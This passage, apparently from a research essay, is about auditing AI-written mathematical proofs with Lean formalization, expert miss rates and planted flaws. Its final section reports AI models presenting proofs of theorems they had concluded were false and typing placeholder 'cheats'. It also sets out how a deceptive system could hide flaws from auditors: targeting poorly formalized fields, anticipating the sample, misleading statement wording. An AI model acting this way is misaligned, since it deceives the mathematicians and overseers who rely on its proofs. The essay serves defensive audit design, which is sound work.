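The wait between acceptance and the start of formalization could still reflect the quality of expert checking, because formalizers might hear doubts about a proof and start on it sooner. Flawed proofs would then have shorter waits than sound ones. Auditors can test this by recording when each formalization starts and comparing the two groups. If the waits are similar, they don't help identify flawed proofs. The time from the start of formalization to exposure may be slightly more informative, because a subtle flaw could take longer to find. But it also depends on the order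 in which the formalizer works and on how much of the cited mathematics is already formalized in Lean.

Errors found by readers are different because their discovery depends on someone noticing them. Wiles announced his first proof in June 1993, and a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap two months into an intensive check by several mathematicians. That lag is evidence of how quickly determined experts can find a serious gap.

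Sometimes there is no lag to measure. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a project in which AI systems proved a conjecture and formalized the proof before anyone had written the conventional paper. It notes that formalization usually comes months or years after publication. If more projects reverse the order, the proofs that still have a lag will mostly be those hardest to formalize, so the average lag could rise even as the tools improve.

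In a scheduled audit, the auditors choose the lag. If they formalize every sampled proof 12 months after acceptance, they will find the flaws a little after 12 months, and if they start at six months, the lag will be about half as long. Putter and Andersen describe a similar effect in cancer trials, where doctors check for tumour growth only at planned visits, so the survival curve drops in steps. In those trials the tumour grew at an unknown time between two visits, whereas a proof's flaw was already there at acceptance, so auditors have no unknown date to estimate.

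The useful result of a scheduled audit is the flaw rate. Suppose auditors draw 200 accepted proofs, and readers find errors in four of them before month 12. The auditors then formalize the other 196 and find flaws in ten, so the flaw rate is 14 out of 200, or 7%. If they counted only the errors found by formalization, they would report 5%, and a longer wait might lower that figure because readers would have more time to find errors first. Because all 200 proofs have a verdict, the auditors don't have to guess where the count of exposed errors would level off. Any proof they couldn't finish formalizing would still be censored.

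### How long a false result can be built upon

The lag measures how long other people may have relied on a flawed result, which was 20 years for the two-Higgs-doublet theorem. For this purpose, the lag should end when anyone makes the error public, whether or not they used Lean.

Suppose experts accept 1,000 proofs a year and 5% are flawed. If these rates stay constant and the average flaw takes 20 years to come out, there will be

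50 × 20 = 1,000

flawed proofs in circulation at any time. If the average falls to two years, there will be 100. Faster formalization can therefore make the literature much safer even if experts miss just as many errors as before.

Someone who wants to build on a theorem needs to know how likely its proof is to be flawed if no flaw has come out so far. The mixture formula gives this as

p·S_u(t) / S(t)

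With a flaw rate of 10% and lags spread evenly over 24 months, the chance that an accepted proof has an undiscovered flaw is 10% on the day of acceptance and about 5% a year later. But the chance falls only because formalizers have been working through the proofs. If someone knows that nobody has tried to formalize a particular proof, its age is reassuring only to the extent that careful readers have been checking it.

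Averages can hide the most damaging cases. Charniga and colleagues recommend reporting several points of the distribution, including the 95th and 99th percentiles. With enough data, an auditor could then report how long the 5% of errors that took longest to find had lasted.

### A data template

There seems to be no standard format for recording these dates, so the format below is a proposal, filled in for three known cases. Each accepted text gets its own entry, so Wiles's 1993 proof would be listed separately from the corrected version he published in 1995.

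| Field | Two-Higgs-doublet stability | Enomoto's algebra paper | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | journal paper, 2006 | draft, July 2026 | Wiles's published proof, 1995 |
| Written by | people | mostly AI systems, directed by Enomoto | people |
| Acceptance | 2006, using publication as a substitute | none on record | May 1995, using publication as a substitute |
| Formalization began | not recorded | July 31, 2026 | August 7, 2026 |
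| Formalized by | Tooby-Smith | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude |
| Faithful to the text? | yes, for the faulty step | yes, after corrections | no, it followed a simplified version |
| Outcome | false theorem | gaps in two proofs | theorem confirmed, Wiles's text not tested |
| Date of outcome | 2026 | August 1, 2026 | August 17, 2026 |
| Found first by a reader? | no | no | not applicable |
| Lag | 20 years | undefined | censored after 31 years |

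Enomoto dates the algebra paper's conjecture to July 6, 2026, so the faulty proofs of its cases were at most 26 days old when formalization exposed them.

His paper also shows why an auditor should date a formalization's completion from the final comparison with the manuscript. GPT-5.6-Sol had formalized almost all of the paper by August 7. Two days later, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the formalized main theorem still relied on assumptions that the paper doesn't make. The formalization wasn't complete until August 10.

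Auditors will have trouble filling in these fields afterwards. The repository for the Lean proof of the unit-distance counterexample, plby's *Erdos90*, keeps the AI model's original Lean proof separate from the version prepared for LeanEval. But its description doesn't include the date experts accepted the written proof, or whether formalizing it exposed any defects. Formalizers should record both while they work.

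## What the counts say about expert checking

Auditors can learn how many accepted proofs are flawed by formalizing them. That number depends both on how well experts catch flaws and on how many flawed proofs they received, so it doesn't measure the experts' skill on its own. For example, if nobody submits a flawed proof, experts who approve everything will have a perfect record.

### A flaw rate that falls while experts miss more

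Let π be the share of submitted proofs that are flawed, m the expert miss rate, and s the chance that experts accept a sound proof. Of all submissions, a share πm is flawed and accepted, and a share (1 − π)s is sound and accepted. The flaw rate among accepted proofs is therefore

f = πm / (πm + (1 − π)s)

Here is an invented example with 1,000 submissions from each of two AI models and s = 0.95.

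| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed submissions | 400 | 100 |
| Expert miss rate | 10% | 45% |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 40 | 45 |
| Sound proofs accepted | 570 | 855 |
| Flaw rate among accepted proofs | 6.6% | 5.0% |

Experts miss more than four times the share of flaws in the later model's proofs that they missed in the earlier model's. An audit of accepted proofs would still show an improvement, because the later model produces far fewer flawed proofs.

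We can infer almost nothing about m from a flaw rate of 5% alone. With that rate, experts miss 7.5% of flaws if 40% of submissions are flawed, but 95% if only 5% are, in which case they accept flawed proofs as readily as sound ones.

In the example, the share of submissions that experts accept also rises, from 61% to 90%, and people would probably credit the AI. Real scores are ambiguous in the same way. In First Proof's second batch, which Abouzaid and colleagues ran in June 2026, a system called ProofCouncil passed on six of the nine problems it answered. In October's third batch it got nine out of ten, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. The problems and the rubric changed between batches, but even with identical ones, the scores would still be expert verdicts, which could rise because the proofs got better or because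 the experts missed more errors. Better proofs are the likelier explanation, but we can't confirm that from the scores alone.

The miss rate could well rise as models improve, because AI systems increasingly check proofs before any expert reads them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted manuscript in which the checker OSVerify caught a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired it, three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify then caught another one that broke the proof. Errors that such reviews miss are likely to be hard for people to see too, especially in the polished prose that AI models write.

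So m can rise because flaws become subtler, even if experts read as well as before. Suppose they miss 5% of easy flaws and 55% of subtle ones. If 90% of flaws are easy, m is 10%, and if only 20% are easy, m is 45%. Anyone who relies on the experts' approval is worse off when m rises, whether the cause is subtler flaws or worse reading.

### Formalizing rejected proofs too

One remedy is to formalize a random sample of the proofs that experts rejected. If A is the share of submissions they accepted and r is the flaw rate among the rejected ones, then

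m = fA / (fA + r(1 − A))

For the later model, A is 0.90 and f is 0.05. Of the 100 rejected proofs, 55 are flawed, so r is 0.55 and the formula gives 0.045/(0.045 + 0.055), or 45%.

The rejected sample can be fairly small. With 200 accepted and 50 rejected proofs per model, the 95% range for m would be roughly 6% to 16% for the earlier model and 30% to 61% for the later one. Most of the uncertainty comes from the accepted proofs, because so few of them are flawed. At the earlier estimate of about $900 in AI costs per paper, 50 rejected proofs would add about $45,000.

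*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) used this design to test an AI judge, with human reviewers in place of Lean. The judge passed 42.3% of the proofs. Reviewers then checked samples of the passed and failed proofs. They found fault with 8.7% of the passed sample and accepted 18.1% of the failed sample. By these figures, the judge missed about 7% of flawed proofs and rejected about 21% of sound ones. Calculating either rate required the sample of failed proofs.

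Auditing rejected proofs raises practical problems. Journals turn down many correct papers as uninteresting, so referees would have to record a separate verdict on correctness. Authors would have to agree to the audit, and the auditors would need the rejected text, not the version the author later repaired. But referees often identify the step to test in their reports. If that step is false, the auditors can stop, and only proofs that the referees wrongly rejected need a complete formalization.

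First Proof's second batch would be a good place to start an audit, because all the solutions and reports are public. The editors passed 17 of the 39 solutions and rejected 22. At least five of the 22 admitted that they were incomplete, so experts deserve little credit for catching those. If formalization confirmed the other 17 rejections and found all 17 passes sound, the experts would have caught every flaw that a submission hadn't admitted. But with so few flawed proofs, their true miss rate could still be as high as 16%.

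### Planting flaws

Auditors can also give experts proofs with planted flaws. If experts accept 18 of 40 such proofs, their miss rate on these flaws is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 60%. Auditors get this result as soon as the experts finish reading, without anyone having to formalize the proofs.

Such an audit would mainly take experts' time. First Proof brought its 30 referees together for two days to grade 39 solutions, so grading 40 planted proofs would take a similar effort. The experts would have to agree beforehand to receive some doctored proofs, which might make them read more carefully than usual. The auditors would also have to keep the planted flaws out of the literature.

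A more serious problem is that the miss rate depends largely on which flaws the auditor chooses to plant. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of varying severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and almost every AI reviewer it tested caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. If human readers of proofs are similar, an auditor who plants only wrong signs will learn little about how often experts overlook a missing case.

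### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Planted errors probably won't resemble the ones AI makes unless the auditors design them with care. Abouzaid and colleagues report that AI-written solutions tended to treat routine parts meticulously and gloss over the hardest steps. One solution cited a theorem that was practically the problem itself, and attributed it to a paper that doesn't contain it. Another applied a result everywhere, though it holds only almost everywhere, which means it may fail on a set of total size zero. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) also lists invented citations and unjustified premises among the typical faults, though it tested these categories on only eight proofs from an older model. Auditors could imitate such flaws by making a cited theorem slightly stronger than it is, or by deleting the justification of the hardest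 step.

Experiments provide some evidence of a difference, but in AI models rather than human readers. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models to correct planted errors in tasks such as multiplication and Sudoku. Two model families performed more than 40 percentage points worse on their own errors than on planted ones.

Auditors could instead use natural errors that someone has already found. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a test built from corrections that authors made to their own preprints, and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* collects 24 errors that First Proof's referees found. These errors are probably easier to spot than average, because someone noticed them by reading. Late-exposed errors would be harder than average, since experts have missed each of them at least once. If auditors gave both kinds to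 new experts, the true miss rate would probably lie between the two they measured.

Auditors can also ask an AI model to prove something false. They then know that the proof is flawed, but the flaw is in the model's own style. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes a false claim about minimum spanning trees, the networks that connect a set of points with the lowest total edge weight. Several models invented properties of graphs when trying to prove it. The expert who graded Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempt gave it zero, objecting to "made up facts" and possibly missing cases. For an audit, the claim should be obscure enough that experts can't reject the proof just because they already know the claim is false.

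### What experts do with known errors

No one seems to have published a miss rate for experts reading research-level AI-written proofs with known errors. In the closest experiment, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors by hand in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, each meant to lower the mark by a certain amount. Two experts graded each of the 48 solutions out of seven. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one mark of each other 85% of the time. Ospanov and colleagues also had an AI system plant errors, and two experts checked each of 50 solutions from that set. The experts' marks were within one of the intended mark about 83% of the time.

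This suggests that experts notice most planted errors in short proofs, or at least that they deduct about the right number of marks. But an expert can miss an error and still give nearly the right mark, and two experts can agree because they both missed the same error.

*The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports that human judges accepted 43% of more than 5,000 AI-written proofs in a larger collection, the Open Proof Corpus, and that the judges were 90.4% accurate. If 57% of the proofs were flawed, the judges could have missed anywhere from none of the flawed proofs, if they only erred by rejecting correct ones, to about 17% of them, if they only erred by accepting flawed ones. Ospanov and colleagues give the same 90.4% figure for agreement between competition graders, so it may measure consistency rather than accuracy.

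In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, the two experts confirmed 26 of 29 errors that an AI checker had flagged. However, they received the checker's explanation of each error along with the proof, and confirming an error is easier than finding one. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, an AI judge's score for telling valid from invalid proofs was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged specific suspected errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Human experts probably also benefit from being shown suspected errors, so the 26 confirmations are weak evidence of how many errors the two experts would have found unaided.

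### Correcting for the audit's own mistakes

Formalizers also miss flaws and raise false alarms. An audit's sensitivity, Se, is the chance that it flags a flawed proof, and its specificity, Sp, is the chance that it clears a sound one. If f is the true flaw rate among accepted proofs, the share that the audit flags is

q = Se·f + (1 − Sp)(1 − f)

Solving for f gives

f = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

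Epidemiologists use this formula to correct for imperfect medical tests, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in the same way. If an audit flags 10% of accepted proofs with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the estimated share of flawed proofs is 0.08/0.78, or 10.3%. Out of 1,000 accepted proofs, about 103 would be flawed. The audit would flag about 82 of these and 18 sound ones.

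The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel here, but silent repair can change that. Each silent repair lets a flawed proof pass, which lowers the audit's sensitivity. The next table keeps the true flaw rate at 10.3% and shows what happens if the auditors still assume a sensitivity of 0.80.

| Flaws silently repaired, out of those the audit would have flagged | Actual sensitivity | Share flagged | Estimated flaw rate |
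|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 10.0% | 10.3% |
| a quarter | 0.60 | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| half | 0.40 | 5.9% | 5.0% |

Better AI formalizers may repair more flaws on their own. The estimated flaw rate could then halve over a few years even if the proofs and the experts stayed the same. Auditors can guard against this by planting flaws for the formalizers as well, and remeasuring sensitivity whenever they change tools.

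Specificity matters even more when flaws are rare. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the correction requires unbiased estimates of a test's accuracy, which are themselves uncertain. If formalizers report 32 of 40 planted flaws, their sensitivity is 0.80, with a 95% range of about 0.65 to 0.90. Across that range, the corrected flaw rate runs from 9% to 13%. If formalizers wrongly flag one of 50 proofs known to be sound, their specificity is 0.98, with a range of about 0.90 to nearly 1. Across that range, the corrected flaw rate runs from zero to 12%.

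The best protection is to count a step as false only when someone has disproved it in Lean, which makes false alarms very rare. This doesn't work for gaps, where the step may be true but lacks a proof, so specialists still have to judge those.

False alarms are also more common for difficult material. *From Alarms to Probabilities* is about people who check recordings of industrial machines for faults. It estimates that they wrongly flag 5% to 10% of the clearer recordings and 15% to 30% in a group with many hard cases, so it corrects each group separately. Proof auditors should likewise correct each stratum separately before combining the results.

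Auditors can make an estimate of the number of mistakes worse if they correct only for false flags or only for missed mistakes. In *To Err Is Human*, experts confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 possible mistakes that an AI reviewer had flagged in 60 papers. Correcting only for false flags would lower the reviewer's raw count, but the reviewer also missed some mistakes, so the true number could be higher than the raw count.

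### What would count as a warning

Expert detection is failing if the miss rate rises over successive models, after correction for the audit's own mistakes. The flaw rate among accepted proofs can rise or fall while this happens, so it is less useful than a comparison of miss rates on natural flaws and on planted flaws of constant difficulty. The miss rate on natural flaws should be calculated from both accepted and rejected proofs.

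| Flaw rate among accepted proofs | Miss rate, natural flaws | Miss rate, planted flaws | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | steady | steady | more of the submissions are flawed |
| falls | steady | steady | fewer of the submissions are flawed |
| rises or falls | rises | steady | natural flaws have become harder to see |
| rises or falls | rises | rises | experts are reading less well |

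The last two rows are both warnings, but they require different responses. If the flaws are harder to see, experts need better tools, or a Lean proof to go with the written one. If experts are reading less well, perhaps because they have too many proofs to check, they need more time or fewer proofs.

The first row could easily cause a false alarm. If experts always miss 10% of flaws and the flawed share of submissions goes from 10% to 40%, the flaw rate among accepted proofs rises from 1.2% to 6.6%. A growing list of errors found later isn't a warning either, since people may just be formalizing more proofs. If the flaw rate jumps when the auditors adopt a better formalizer, they should run it on the earlier sample before concluding that expert checking got worse.

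*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined the ten results that OpenAI published in August and identified "no surviving confirmed substantive mathematical error" in them. This is reassuring about the theorems, but we can learn little from it about how often experts miss errors, because any error that somebody found and corrected no longer counts as surviving.

Auditors must also keep the acceptance rule the same. *RMA* (2026) assigned at least three experts to each problem from First Proof's first batch and counted a solution as correct only if all of them judged it correct. If one expert misses 45% of flaws, three who err independently would all miss the same flaw only 9% of the time. Experts tend to trust the same citations, so the actual improvement would be smaller. Switching from one reader to three could still hide a decline in how well each reader catches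 flaws.

The auditors should set the threshold for a warning before they see any data. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent comparisons have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Allowing only a 0.5% chance per comparison keeps the overall chance below 5%. With 200 accepted and 50 rejected proofs per model, an increase in the miss rate from 10% to 45% would almost certainly trigger a warning at this stricter threshold. An increase from 10% to 20% probably wouldn't, even though it means that experts miss twice as many flaws.

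An audit takes months to produce even a clear warning. If experts need six months to read enough proofs from a new model, and formalizing and grading take another three, the auditors would report after nine months, or after 21 if they first wait a year, as in the scheduled audit described earlier. First Proof tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at the end of May 2026 and published results for GPT-6 Astra in mid-October, four and a half months later. At that pace, OpenAI would have replaced the audited model, perhaps twice, before even the faster audit was finished.

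### Is a late warning any use?

The audit is too slow to serve as an alarm, because by the time its warning arrives, experts are reading proofs from a different model with different flaws. Planting flaws in the proofs experts check would reveal a problem months earlier.

The audit can calibrate indicators that are available sooner than formalization results. The registry would already hold the experts' confidence in each proof, and the auditors could add whether the experts disagreed and whether an AI checker flagged anything. Once formalization shows, months later, which accepted proofs were flawed, the auditors can see which indicators predicted the flaws.

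Take OSVerify, with the 60% catch rate and 5% false-alarm rate given earlier. If it flags 9% of a new model's accepted proofs, the correction formula gives a flaw rate of

(0.09 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 7.3%

within days. But if OSVerify catches only 30% of the flawed proofs that experts have accepted, the same 9% implies a flaw rate of 16%. An audit would show which figure is closer to the truth, and without one, the quick estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

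However, the calibration may not carry over to the next model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of automated checkers used in training AI models, concludes that a checker's errors shift as the model it checks improves. It recommends measuring a checker on that model's own outputs. An indicator that has predicted expert misses for three successive models deserves more trust than one calibrated on a single model, but even that indicator could fail on the fourth. Auditors need to keep formalizing a sample from every new model and, while they wait for the results, plant new flaws written in that model's style.

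## Whether the audit would catch a flaw hidden on purpose

The calculations so far assume that flaws are accidental. An AI system that hid a flaw deliberately could put it where experts and formalizers are least likely to look. Lean would still be a strong defence against a false theorem, but much weaker against a bad proof of a true theorem.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate flaws

A flaw is deliberate if the system that wrote the proof had concluded that a step was false or unproved and presented it as sound anyway. Otherwise it is an honest mistake, however misleading the text. The written proof can be identical in both cases, so auditors can't tell which kind of flaw they have found without a record of how the system produced the proof.

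The clearest evidence of deliberate concealment in mathematics comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety tests. Taucher (2025), in *System card*, quoted a passage from it on the Lean community's forum. The model's scratchpad contained the conclusion that a theorem could not be true, but its answer left this out and gave "a plausible-looking proof attempt of a theorem it knows to be false". In another passage quoted on the forum, the model's reasoning includes the point that the user will run the proof in Lean, which won't be able to prove a false theorem. If both passages describe the same episode, the model does not seem to have been planning to get a false theorem accepted.

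Jiang and colleagues recorded a more open shortcut. They asked DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to prove that the automorphisms of a certain eight-element group form a copy of the same group, which is true. The model typed `sorry` in place of a proof and wrote in its reasoning, "This is admittedly cheating". In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a forum thread that Rute (2025) started, Niels Voss recalls that some proofs in the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper were false and passed only because of a bug in an old version of Lean. Listing the axioms those proofs used would have exposed them. Nothing in his account shows that the model exploited the bug deliberately, and training that rewards whatever passes a check can produce such proofs without any intent.

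Models often don't admit that they failed to solve a problem, but that isn't evidence of intent either. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) found that the model admitted failure in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect AI-written solutions, and o3 wrote all but five of the 114. In *QEDBENCH*, o3-deep-research "proved" a false statement in algebra by claiming that every ideal of K[x, y], the polynomials in two variables, has a single generator. The ideal generated by x and y is a counterexample, but the model may have believed the claim. GPT-5 Pro recognised that the claim about spanning trees was false but then "proved" another false statement, which looks like an honest mistake.

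*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which models are told to prove false statements. An answer gets full marks if it states that the statement is false or that the proof works only for a changed version. The rubric has a separate item for whether the model redefined a concept or added an assumption partway through without saying how this affects the statement. Auditors can use the same distinction between disclosed and undisclosed changes, because it depends only on the text.

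Apparently nobody has documented an AI system deliberately hiding a flaw in a research proof that experts then accepted. Auditors can take precautions without first determining intent. Lean's manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it classifies all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

### Why a false theorem should not pass

Confident, polished writing can influence a referee but not Lean's kernel, which checks only the formal proof. A false theorem can't pass if the Lean statement is faithful, the checker is sound, and the formalizers have assumed nothing without proof. For example, formalizing the false claim about K[x, y] would require proving that every ideal in that ring has a single generator, and no valid proof of that exists.

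Faithfulness is probably the weakest of these conditions. Comparator can't confirm that the agreed statement is the right one, and Lean's manual warns that the statement may contain a human error or be misleading. In Rute's thread, Timothy Chow argues that faithfulness is easier to check for famous conjectures than for an ordinary theorem from a preprint. He thinks the average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean version of such a theorem means the same thing as the original, even with a cooperative author. Klowden and Tao write that someone could in theory subtly manipulate key definitions in a shared library such as Mathlib, so reviewers need to check those too.

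People with no ties to the laboratory should write the Lean statement from the frozen text before they see any Lean proof. Two of them could each write a version separately, then try to prove in Lean that the two are equivalent. If the versions differ, someone has misread the text or the text is ambiguous. This would catch a mistake by one of them, but not wording that misled both.

The checker is less likely to be at fault, but AI systems are getting better at finding its bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports fixes for three soundness issues, which are bugs that could have let Lean accept a false statement. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three after using the company's internal models to look for them. Triggering any of them requires deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly to people who check proofs from untrusted sources.

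Using several checkers helps but doesn't guarantee that a hidden flaw will be caught, since two kernels accepted Kumar's flawed Collatz file. Auditors should also reject proofs that rely on running compiled code, because outside checkers can't verify them.

These precautions matter because people may never question a theorem once Lean has accepted it. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* warns that readers familiar with formal systems tend to trust "formally certified" proofs beyond all doubt. Boldt says formalization doesn't provide certainty, but makes a proof much more likely to be correct than a long, novel informal argument.

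A false theorem can also pass if the formalizers assume something false. This is a particular danger with AI-written proofs because models often get citations wrong. *QED* (2026), a paper on a proof-writing system, found errors in a high percentage of the citations in research-level proofs by strong models such as GPT-5.5 when no dedicated checker reviewed them. Some of the cited theorems were invented, and others did not appear in the source. This makes it even more important to copy assumed theorems from their original sources. Rute's rule of thumb is that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust", so formalizers should assume nothing at all for results that many people will rely on.

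Even if all the conditions hold, they guarantee only that a false theorem won't get a complete Lean proof. The attempt to formalize it may end unfinished, like attempts on sound proofs that the formalizers found too hard.

### A true theorem with a bad proof

None of this helps if the theorem is true and only its proof is flawed. A silent repair, like the one Bastounis and colleagues made with the cubic polynomial, can remove a hidden flaw even if everyone formalizing the proof is honest.

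*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* describes AI-written proofs as "fluently wrong", with the problems concentrated in a few unjustified claims on which the rest depends. It attributes the failure of all eight proofs it audited to "premise smuggling", where a proof relies on a premise it hasn't established. Despite the name, this isn't evidence of intent. If such a premise is true, a formalizer may prove it and move on, so others will learn of the gap only if the formalizer logs the added proof.

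Auditors can find deliberately hidden flaws by matching the written proof to the Lean proof step by step. But persuasive prose can influence the people or AI models doing the matching. One precaution is to write each claim in Lean before reading the author's justification for it.

### What would help a deceiver

Chow advises anyone worried about deception to specify a threat model (which adversaries they want to defend against), because nobody can defend against all of them. A state with almost unlimited resources is a different adversary from an AI model that has no malicious intent but talks smoothly and finds subtle bugs. Rute wrote in December 2025 that adversarial Lean proofs had been rare so far. An audit should at least withstand a model that deliberately hides a wrong step from its readers.

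The rule that a model shouldn't formalize its own proofs matters even more here, because without it a deceptive model would be checking its own work. Using a different model only partly solves the problem, since models trained on similar data may overlook the same flaws. People should also formalize a few of the proofs without AI help.

If a system could predict which proofs auditors were likely to formalize, it could be careful only with those. Drawing proofs at random after freezing the text prevents this, but the chance of drawing a flawed proof depends on how many there are. Suppose auditors draw 59 of 1,000 accepted proofs. If 50 contain a hidden flaw, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. With 12 flawed proofs the chance is 52%, and with only one it is 6%. A random sample is therefore good at revealing that a system hides flaws routinely, but it would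 probably miss a single flaw in an important theorem.

Auditors should therefore also formalize every result that people plan to rely on heavily. Each of these results counts once in the estimated flaw rate because it was certain to be chosen.

A system that hides flaws on purpose would also benefit from working in fields that Lean's libraries barely cover. Auditors can sometimes assume that formalized and unformalized proofs in the same field are flawed equally often, but not if the system might be choosing where to put its flaws. In the invented audit of three fields, they could then report only the full range, 1.7% to 55%, instead of the 5.5% estimate. To narrow that range, they would need to put extra effort into a random sample of the hard proofs.

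The flaws that auditors plant to test the formalizers should include some that a separate team designed to be hard to find. If the auditors planted 40 such flaws and the formalizers reported them all, the auditors could be 95% confident that the formalizers miss no more than about 7% of flaws like these. An AI system might still hide flaws of a kind the team hadn't thought of.

### When a suspect proof can't be formalized

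A failed formalization is a reason to investigate but weak evidence of a false theorem. Suppose 5% of the theorems in a sample are false, and the formalizers fail on all of these and on a quarter of the true ones. A theorem they fail on then has a 17% chance of being false. If a second team also fails, and its failures on true theorems are independent of the first team's, the chance rises to 46%. The real increase would be smaller, because both teams would probably struggle with the same hard proofs.

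The auditors should isolate the smallest step they can't prove in Lean and state it as a separate theorem. They can look for a proof or a counterexample themselves, and they can also ask the AI system that wrote the original proof to prove the step in Lean, because the kernel will check the result. They should give little weight to another explanation in prose, which could be as persuasive and as wrong as the first.

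If the matter is unresolved at the deadline, the auditors should warn anyone who relies on the theorem. Specialists can conclude that the written proof has a gap without knowing whether the missing step is true.

Who tried to formalize the proof also matters. Chow suggests a test case, Gordeev and Haeusler's claimed proof that NP = PSPACE, which would mean that two classes of computational problems are the same. Chow doesn't expect the proof to be correct, but he believes Haeusler is serious about formalizing it and might concede that it is incomplete or wrong if Lean keeps rejecting it. Repeated failure by an author who understands the argument and wants it to work is stronger evidence of a flaw than failure by outsiders who find an AI-written proof hard to follow.

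Disproving a step shows that the proof is flawed, but not that anyone hid the flaw on purpose. In the Claude Opus 4 case, the evidence of intent was in the scratchpad. Laboratories should therefore keep the model's reasoning with the frozen text, although the reasoning may be incomplete. A cluster of flaws in hard-to-formalize fields would be suspicious, but honest mistakes may also be more common there.

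### Which hidden flaws would come to light

Nobody seems to have tested an audit like this against deliberately hidden flaws, so the table gives only rough judgements. They apply to an audit with independent formalizers, human review of the statements, and several up-to-date checkers.

| Hidden flaw | Would the audit expose it? |
|---|---|
| false theorem in a well-covered field | probably, if auditors draw it and follow up the failed formalization |
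| false step in the proof of a true theorem | probably, if formalizers test every written step, but otherwise often not |
| true step with no justification | sometimes, because specialists must decide whether a reader could supply it |
| false theorem whose wording misleads the people who state it in Lean | probably not |
| flaw in a proof that nobody can yet formalize | no, but the proof stays in the count as unverified |
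| single flaw in a proof outside the sample | no |
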